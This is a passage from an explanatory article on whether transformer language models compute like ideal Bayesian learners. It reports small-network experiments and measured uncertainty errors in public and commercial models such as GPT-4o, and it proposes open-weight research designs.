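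Reshuffling the symbols makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian who can read the new order, so the explanation for the failure has to come from what a transformer can learn to compute. A network trained only to undo the shuffling was always right, but when it also had to do the addition, it was right 18.6 per cent of the time. Here, comparison with the Bayesian model reveals the failure, but only an account of the steps in the computation can explain it. Griffiths and colleagues themselves say that researchers need to better understand when one kind of system implements another.

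### From small networks to large ones

Most of the wind-tunnel networks had 2 to 3 million weights, while GPT-3 has about 65,000 times as many. Each small network also learned a narrow task from data with exactly the right prior. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether the structures they found also appear in large models trained on ordinary text.

Their study of public language models had mixed results. They tested five models, with 410 million to 16 billion weights, on prompts containing up to eight words labelled positive or negative. Average errors in uncertainty ranged from 0.23 bits for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.59 bits for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These errors are large because a choice between two equally likely labels has only one bit of uncertainty. As the number of examples grew, the activations tended to move along one main direction in every model except DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which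 compresses the information that attention uses.

Dalal and colleagues gave the pairing task to five larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with about 0.01 for the researchers' own small transformer. The comparison is unfair to the large models because the prompt specified only that the code was one-to-one, which doesn't imply a prior of one half for pairing. Part of the gap may therefore come from a different prior rather than faulty updating. The researchers also had to estimate the large models' forecasts from 20 samples or from the five most likely tokens. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

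GPT-4o gave the correct answer a probability of 98.7 per cent where the evidence for pairing was strong. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it was right only 9 per cent of the time, close to the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing among 16 numbers. This may be another case of a model failing to use information it has, although the researchers used only one form of prompt.

Outside researchers cannot read or change the activations of commercial models with private weights, so they face much the same difficulty as psychologists. Models with public weights are better suited to this research. Agarwal and colleagues suggest taking tasks with an exact posterior and embedding them in natural language. Researchers could include such tasks in the training text of a medium-sized model, vary how common each hypothesis is, and test whether changing the same activations shifts the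 model's prior in both the artificial tasks and ordinary prompts.
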